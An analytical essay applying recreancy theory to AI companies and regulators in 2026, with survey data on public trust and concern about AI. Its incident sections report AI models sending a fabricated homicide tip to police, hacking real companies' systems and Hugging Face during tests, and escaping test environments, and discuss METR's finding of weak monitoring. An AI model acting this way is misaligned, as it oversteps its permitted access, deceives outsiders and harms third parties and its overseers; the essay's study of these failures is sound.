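AI companies have less obvious duties than a police department, which has legal duties to the people it serves, because they are private businesses that nobody appointed to manage the risks of AI. Some of their duties come from laws that apply to everyone, such as those against breaking into other people's computers. Companies take on others by making public promises, such as to test their models for dangerous behavior and publish the results. These promises create duties because people rely on them and governments may regulate less because of them. People also generally expect a company to be honest about a hazard it understands better than anyone else, though they can reasonably disagree about how much this requires.

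Anyone who accuses an institution of recreancy has to identify the duty and who entrusted the institution with it, and then establish what the institution did. They should also distinguish a lack of competence from a lack of fiduciary responsibility, and consider the institution's reply.

### Anthropic's tests on real systems

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. The model posed as someone with information about the killing, as Viviani (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude AI model sends fake homicide tip to Philadelphia police*. Anthropic told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved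 murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Sending invented evidence to a murder investigation is clearly wrong, even if no contract forbids it. The basic facts are undisputed, so this is a failure rather than an allegation. It looks mainly like a failure of competence, since Anthropic let a model act on live websites without supervising it closely enough to notice what it had done. Fiduciary responsibility would be in question if the company knew about the tip for weeks before telling the police, but the delay alone does not establish that it did.

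Anthropic described this and similar incidents two days later in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It called their impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The tip probably did have minimal impact, because it ended up marked as spam. But recreancy depends on how carefully an institution does its duty, and Anthropic was lucky that the tip did no more damage.

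Anthropic also had an earlier reason to check its tests. On July 30, it disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

Freudenburg described a similar gap between organizations' responsibilities in the crash of an Air New Zealand sightseeing flight that hit Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing 257 people. The airline's navigation staff had changed the destination in the plane's computer, and it was nobody's job to tell the pilot. Anthropic's case is less excusable in one respect, because a company that tests a model's ability to attack computers has an obvious reason to check whether the model can reach real ones.

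In its assessment of these incidents, Anthropic conceded that the models' actions were "misaligned", meaning they departed from what the company intended. But it argued that the models kept to the exercises they had been given, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid what they did. It considered such behavior unlikely in ordinary use. These points matter for judging how dangerous the models are, but they do not excuse the company's failure to isolate them. Anthropic also published evidence against itself. When it altered the record of one incident to make it clearer that the targets were real, its Claude Mythos 5 model still attacked. A company that cared only about its reputation would probably have kept that result private.

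### Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic has publicly committed to assessing the dangers of its models, and it reported that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, examined this claim in October in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

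A conclusion can therefore be correct but poorly supported. For more than a decade at Valdez, anyone who predicted a year without a disaster would have been right, whatever the state of the emergency equipment. If the risk is low because models have limited capabilities, it could rise as they improve, and METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the increase.

The review is good evidence that the assessment was inadequate, but weaker evidence of recreancy. Confidently ruling out misalignment is a very high standard, and perhaps no company has the technical competence to meet it yet. The finding about Anthropic's candor is more troubling. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Companies can have good reasons to withhold security details, but these omissions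 gave readers too favorable a picture. However, Anthropic did show the examples to an outside critic.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026). The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had been told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

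The public can reasonably expect a company to let its safety staff report bad news, and OpenAI can reasonably expect its staff to protect confidential information. If the researchers are right, the company failed in its fiduciary responsibility. If OpenAI is right, it enforced a legitimate rule, and its remarks about the researchers were a response to the dispute rather than diversionary reframing. The public statements don't settle which account is true, so the company's failure remains an allegation. The messages to METR and the findings of OpenAI's investigation would be much better evidence.

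The dismissals could do harm either way. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement over safety. If employees now keep their doubts to themselves, managers will hear even less than Freudenburg's calculation predicts.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". That may fairly describe what the break-in means for AI in general, but it does not address whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

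California sued OpenAI on November 16. The state argues that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. OpenAI had a clear duty to keep its tests out of other people's systems, and it did not do so. A court has yet to decide whether the attack was foreseeable or whether OpenAI's precautions were legally inadequate.

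California sued within four months, so it did not ignore the incident. But the lawsuit came after the damage, and it does not show whether state officials had done enough to supervise such tests beforehand, or had any specific duty to do so.

### The European Union's delay and its planned investigations

The European Union's AI Act sets special requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants. In July 2026 the EU postponed these requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The European Commission, which proposed the delay, had argued that the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready.

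The delay is hard to call recreancy, because regulators cannot neglect to enforce a duty that is not yet in force, and lawmakers are entitled to change a timetable they set themselves. Critics can still say that the EU failed to meet an expectation it had created. The delay also fits Freudenburg and Pastor's account of the grey area, since companies gain time while job applicants and others bear whatever risk the rules would have reduced. But the same amendment banned AI apps that create fake nude images of people, so the EU was not simply giving way to industry.

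The Commission's duty is clearer for general-purpose models such as Claude and those behind ChatGPT. Since August 2, 2026, it has had the power to evaluate them, restrict their sale and fine their makers. In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps that month. The plan followed disclosures by both companies that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think that an exemption for research puts such tests outside the law. If they are right, the Commission may have no power to punish the most serious incidents so far.

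## Trust in AI institutions and public concern about AI

The incidents of 2026 gave people reasons to doubt AI companies, but Americans were worried about AI before then. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of US adults who feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023 and then hardly changed. It was 52 percent again in late June 2026, shortly before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so news of the break-ins cannot explain most of the concern. Beliefs about institutions might still explain it, because people can think a company neglects its duties without knowing of any particular incident.

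### What recreancy predicts about AI

Freudenburg's theory predicts that concern about AI depends more on what people believe about AI companies and regulators than on what they know about the technology. It predicts that an engineer who thinks companies rush their safety tests will worry, while someone who has no idea how a chatbot works but trusts its maker will be fairly calm, like Weber's streetcar passenger.

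Other explanations predict different patterns:

- **Lack of knowledge:** people who know more about AI worry less, whatever they think of the companies.
- **General dislike of technology:** people who worry about AI also dislike other new technologies and see little good in AI.
- **Political identity:** concern follows party, and shifts when party leaders change their position.
- **Fear of the hazard itself:** people worry even if they think companies and regulators are doing their best, because they doubt that anyone's best is good enough.

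The last of these can be perfectly reasonable. A careful company may still build something that it cannot control.

### Levels of concern and trust

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, in which 64 percent of 2,140 US adults said AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent said too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five US surveys that used random samples and finds more negative than positive views in all of them. Roser also cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Roser reasonably takes this to mean that most Americans believe the risk exists, but people can be "somewhat concerned" about something they think very unlikely.

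Americans are unusually negative about AI. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings in 34 of 37 countries. The trust surveys below are all American, so their results may not hold elsewhere.

Few Americans trust AI companies. Anthropic (2026) published a survey of 51,993 people aged 16 and over, which the polling firm YouGov ran online in November and December 2025. Only 15 percent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. Anthropic has an interest in the subject, but this result is unfavorable to it. In a May 2026 survey of 3,270 adults by Bentley University and Gallup, 27 percent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. This figure is higher,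 but the question covers banks and supermarkets as well as AI developers.

Trust in government is also low. In Anthropic's survey, 20 percent trusted the federal government to make decisions about AI, while 43 percent trusted independent experts. Yet 71 percent wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65 percent of the 1,320 US adults it surveyed in June and July 2026 thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI.

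People can want AI regulated without trusting the regulator, since they may prefer a weak regulator to none. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?*, based on more than 1,600 respondents, found that Americans trusted the government twice as much as Anthropic to judge whether a model is safe. But a January 2026 Fox News poll found that voters overwhelmingly thought AI was moving too fast for the government to regulate properly, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*.

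High concern and low trust don't by themselves support Freudenburg's theory. If 85 percent of people do not trust AI companies and 64 percent think AI is developing too fast, about 54 percent would hold both views even if the two were unrelated. To test the theory, researchers have to find out whether the people who trust least also worry most.

### How trust relates to perceived risk

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) uses an online survey of 1,099 US adults, conducted from May to July 2023 with a sample designed to match the census. Perceived risk was measured as people's average agreement with four statements. One was that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and the other three were that AI or robots may harm the respondent, people in the United States, and future generations.

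Three questions measured trust in AI companies. One was about companies in general, one about whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits, and one about whether an AI's creators can control all its current and future versions. The measure of trust in government combined a general question with two about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. The measure of trust in AI systems covered chatbots, language models, robots and game-playing AI. The survey also recorded exposure, meaning how often people encountered AI or news about it.

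| Measure | Correlation with perceived risk |
|---|---|
| Trust in AI systems | −0.43 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.39 |
| Trust in governments (general question only) | −0.31 |
| Trust in governments (all three questions) | −0.12 |
| Exposure to AI | −0.11 |

Trust in companies explains about 15 percent of the variance in perceived risk, and exposure explains about 1 percent. Freudenburg would expect trust to explain more than knowledge, although exposure is only a rough substitute for knowledge. The link between trust and perceived risk is much weaker than in the Montana mine survey, where the correlation was 0.83, or about 69 percent of the variance.

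People who trust AI companies also tend to trust AI systems (the correlation is 0.67), so the figure for companies may partly reflect attitudes toward the technology. A partial correlation removes this overlap by estimating the link among people with the same level of a third variable. For trust in companies (*c*) and perceived risk (*r*), with trust in AI systems (*s*) held constant, it is:

(r꜀ᵣ − r꜀ₛrᵣₛ) ÷ √[(1 − r꜀ₛ²)(1 − rᵣₛ²)] = (−0.39 + 0.67 × 0.43) ÷ √[(1 − 0.67²)(1 − 0.43²)] ≈ −0.15

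Bullock and colleagues did not report this figure, but it follows from their correlations. The same calculation for trust in AI systems, holding trust in companies constant, gives about −0.25. Beliefs about companies therefore seem to matter, but less than beliefs about the technology. This fits poorly with Freudenburg's theory, unless people who say they distrust a chatbot are partly thinking of the company that made it.

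Perceived risk has almost no link to general trust in governments (−0.07) or exposure (0.06) when trust in companies is held constant. Kaikkonen found the same pattern for trust in government in Montana.

### How trust relates to support for regulation

Bullock and colleagues focused mainly on support for regulation, not concern. Their regressions predicted support for slowing AI development and for banning some kinds of AI, such as systems smarter than humans. Demographic variables, political orientation and exposure together explained only 8 percent of the variance in support for slowing AI and 6 percent for bans. The researchers then added trust, and finally perceived risk. Each effect in the table is the change in support, in standard deviations, when a predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

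| Predictor | Slowing AI, trust only | Slowing AI, with risk | Bans, trust only | Bans, with risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in governments | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | 0.49 | – | 0.59 |
| Variance explained | 28% | 46% | 20% | 46% |

People who trusted AI companies or AI systems were less likely to support restrictions. People who trusted governments were more likely to support restrictions, but only after the researchers accounted for the other kinds of trust. Without that adjustment, trust in governments had almost no correlation with support (−0.05 for slowing AI and −0.01 for bans), because people who trust governments tend to trust companies too, and trust in companies is associated with less support.

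The effect also depends on how the researchers measured trust in governments. When they used only the general question, the effect fell to 0.09 for both policies. The other two questions are about governments' power rather than trust in them. People who think governments can regulate AI are, unsurprisingly, more willing to let them do so.

Like Freudenburg's and Kaikkonen's surveys, this one cannot show whether distrust causes concern or the reverse. It also does not measure perceived recreancy directly. The questions about safety over profits and about control come closest, since they correspond roughly to fiduciary responsibility and technical competence, but neither is about whether a company has failed. The Annenberg question about "too little" regulation is about past conduct, but by the government rather than a company. None of these surveys includes a question about whether a particular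 developer of the most advanced AI has neglected a duty. A pollster could name a promise the company had made, such as keeping dangerous tests away from real computers, and ask how carefully the company had kept it.

### Does ignorance explain the concern?

Experts worry less than the public. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to each rate 15 of 71 possible developments in AI, such as AI creating many jobs or seeing humans as a threat. The experts thought the developments were more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did.

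This fits the knowledge-deficit explanation, but experts also differ from the public in other ways. They chose to work on AI, many depend on it for their income, and they may know and trust the people who build it. The experts also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when they judged a scenario's overall value, and learning more facts might not remove that difference. Brauner and colleagues review other studies with conflicting results. One found that people who knew more about ChatGPT saw AI as riskier, while another found that people more familiar with AI trusted it more.

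*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against the idea that people fear AI because they overestimate it, although its survey is more about expectations than risk. It compared US adults with staff at Anthropic. Only 39 percent of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91 percent of the staff. Over half of the staff, but only 5 percent of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, so the public might well become more worried if it came to share the staff's expectations. The staff could be wrong, however, and they have reasons to believe in their employer's product.

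Changes over time also give little support to the ignorance account. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 47 percent of US adults said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI in April 2025, and 45 percent said so in March 2026. It also reports that people used AI more over that period and their views of it became more negative. But people are poor judges of their own knowledge, so a short factual quiz would be better evidence.

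Using AI may still reassure people. In Anthropic's survey, 54 percent of those who used AI at work every day worried about job losses, compared with 70 percent of those who never used it. People who already felt confident about AI may also have adopted it sooner. However, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that, in Gallup's research, wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future.

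### Technology, politics and the hazard itself

A general dislike of technology is a poor explanation for public concern about AI, since about one in four American adults uses a chatbot daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Many people who are optimistic about AI also want more regulation. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse* reports that, in the Annenberg survey, 43 percent of those who expected AI to have a very positive impact on the country still thought the government had done too little to regulate it. To rule out a general dislike of technology, researchers would need to ask the same people about other technologies.

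Politics plays some part. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. The gap had been small a few months earlier, when YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the same month as the AP-NORC poll, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In Bullock and colleagues' 2023 data, conservatives were slightly more likely than liberals to support bans.

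Party loyalty and perceived recreancy are hard to separate here because the president is one of the people responsible for regulating AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67 percent of adults disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI. It also quotes a teacher in Utah who complained that the government would let companies "do whatever they want", which is a complaint about neglected duty regardless of her party.

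The most serious rival explanation for public concern is fear of the hazard itself. The most common fear in Anthropic's survey was job loss, which worried 64 percent of respondents. An AI company could test its models thoroughly, keep every promise it made and still put people out of work, because it sells systems that do people's work. Recreancy explains this fear only if people think the government has a duty to protect workers and is neglecting it. About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll did want the government to make protecting workers a priority.

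Other people fear that nobody can control AI. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, described this fear in a 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. People can have this fear without believing that companies are careless. But many people would call it a failure of duty for a company to build a model that it believes it may be unable to control. The 2026 break-ins are evidence for both views, since they showed that AI agents could attack real systems and that companies had not contained them. We therefore can't tell from a rise in concern after such incidents whether people distrust the companies or fear that nobody can control AI.

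### Why the public relies on regulators

Knowles and Richards (2021) argue in *The Sanction of Authority* that most research on trust in AI focuses on the wrong person, a user who picks a system, judges how reliable it is and decides whether to use it. Someone whose bank uses AI to assess loans may not know this, could not evaluate the software if they did, and may have no practical way to refuse.

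Knowles and Richards conclude that the public cannot sensibly trust or distrust each AI system and can only trust the wider arrangement of rules and enforcement, which they call "AI-as-an-institution". They draw on the sociologist Anthony Giddens to say that this arrangement needs agreed signs of what trustworthy AI looks like, norms reinforced by visible penalties, and bodies with the power to impose those penalties. Companies would document their systems, and expert auditors would examine the documents. The public would not need to read the documents, but would need to know that somebody competent had done so and could act on what they found.

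On this view, people distrust AI because they notice that these safeguards are missing, not because they misunderstand the technology. Freudenburg makes a very similar argument about specialists, but Knowles and Richards place more of the responsibility on regulators. They argue that if companies release untrustworthy AI, the system for regulating it has failed too.

Knowles and Richards offer no survey data, and later surveys support them only in part. Americans prefer independent experts to AI companies, which fits their argument for outside auditors. But an authority can reassure people only if they trust it, and only one in five Americans trusts the federal government to make decisions about AI. In 2023, trust in governments was also only weakly linked to perceived risk, which seems to count against their argument. Knowles and Richards could reply that the system they describe barely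 existed in the United States at the time, so people had little to rely on.

### Winning trust that is deserved

If concern depends on beliefs about institutions, campaigns that explain how AI works will probably do little to reduce it. Knowles and Richards suggest that such explanations could even erode trust by implying that people have to judge AI systems for themselves. This is plausible, though nobody appears to have tested it on the public. Knowles and Richards do recommend some messages, such as that AI is under human control and works only in narrow settings. That advice is now outdated, because AI agents have escaped their test environments and a company that gave this reassurance in 2026 would be asking for trust it had not earned.

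Disclosure is more useful when it reaches people who can check it. Few members of the public could have found the weaknesses that METR identified in Anthropic's risk report. Knowles and Richards also want institutions to acknowledge publicly when they find and withdraw harmful AI. But an honest company may then look worse than one that hides its failures. Regulators could reduce this disadvantage by requiring every company to report incidents in the same way.

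Enforcement has an advantage over both, because it can change what companies do as well as what people believe. Many Americans also say they want it. In Anthropic's survey, 47 percent chose legal liability for harm as one of the three best ways to make sure AI serves humanity, and 29 percent chose independent watchdogs with real power. Liability works only if courts and regulators can establish what went wrong, so an agency without technical staff might penalize the wrong company or nobody.

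Raising trust in an institution doesn't help if the institution doesn't deserve it. Bullock and colleagues found that people who trusted AI companies more were less likely to support slowing AI down. If trust causes that difference, a successful advertising campaign by a careless company would weaken the political pressure on it to improve. This would resemble Freudenburg and Pastor's laxity-legitimacy loop, in which public deference lets an agency relax. Undeserved distrust is also harmful, since a patient might refuse a reliable diagnostic tool because of another company's misconduct.

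A better aim is for the public to trust careful companies and distrust careless ones. An average trust score cannot show whether people do this. Pollsters could ask how much people trust each of several named AI companies, then compare the answers with what outside evaluators have found about each company's safety work.
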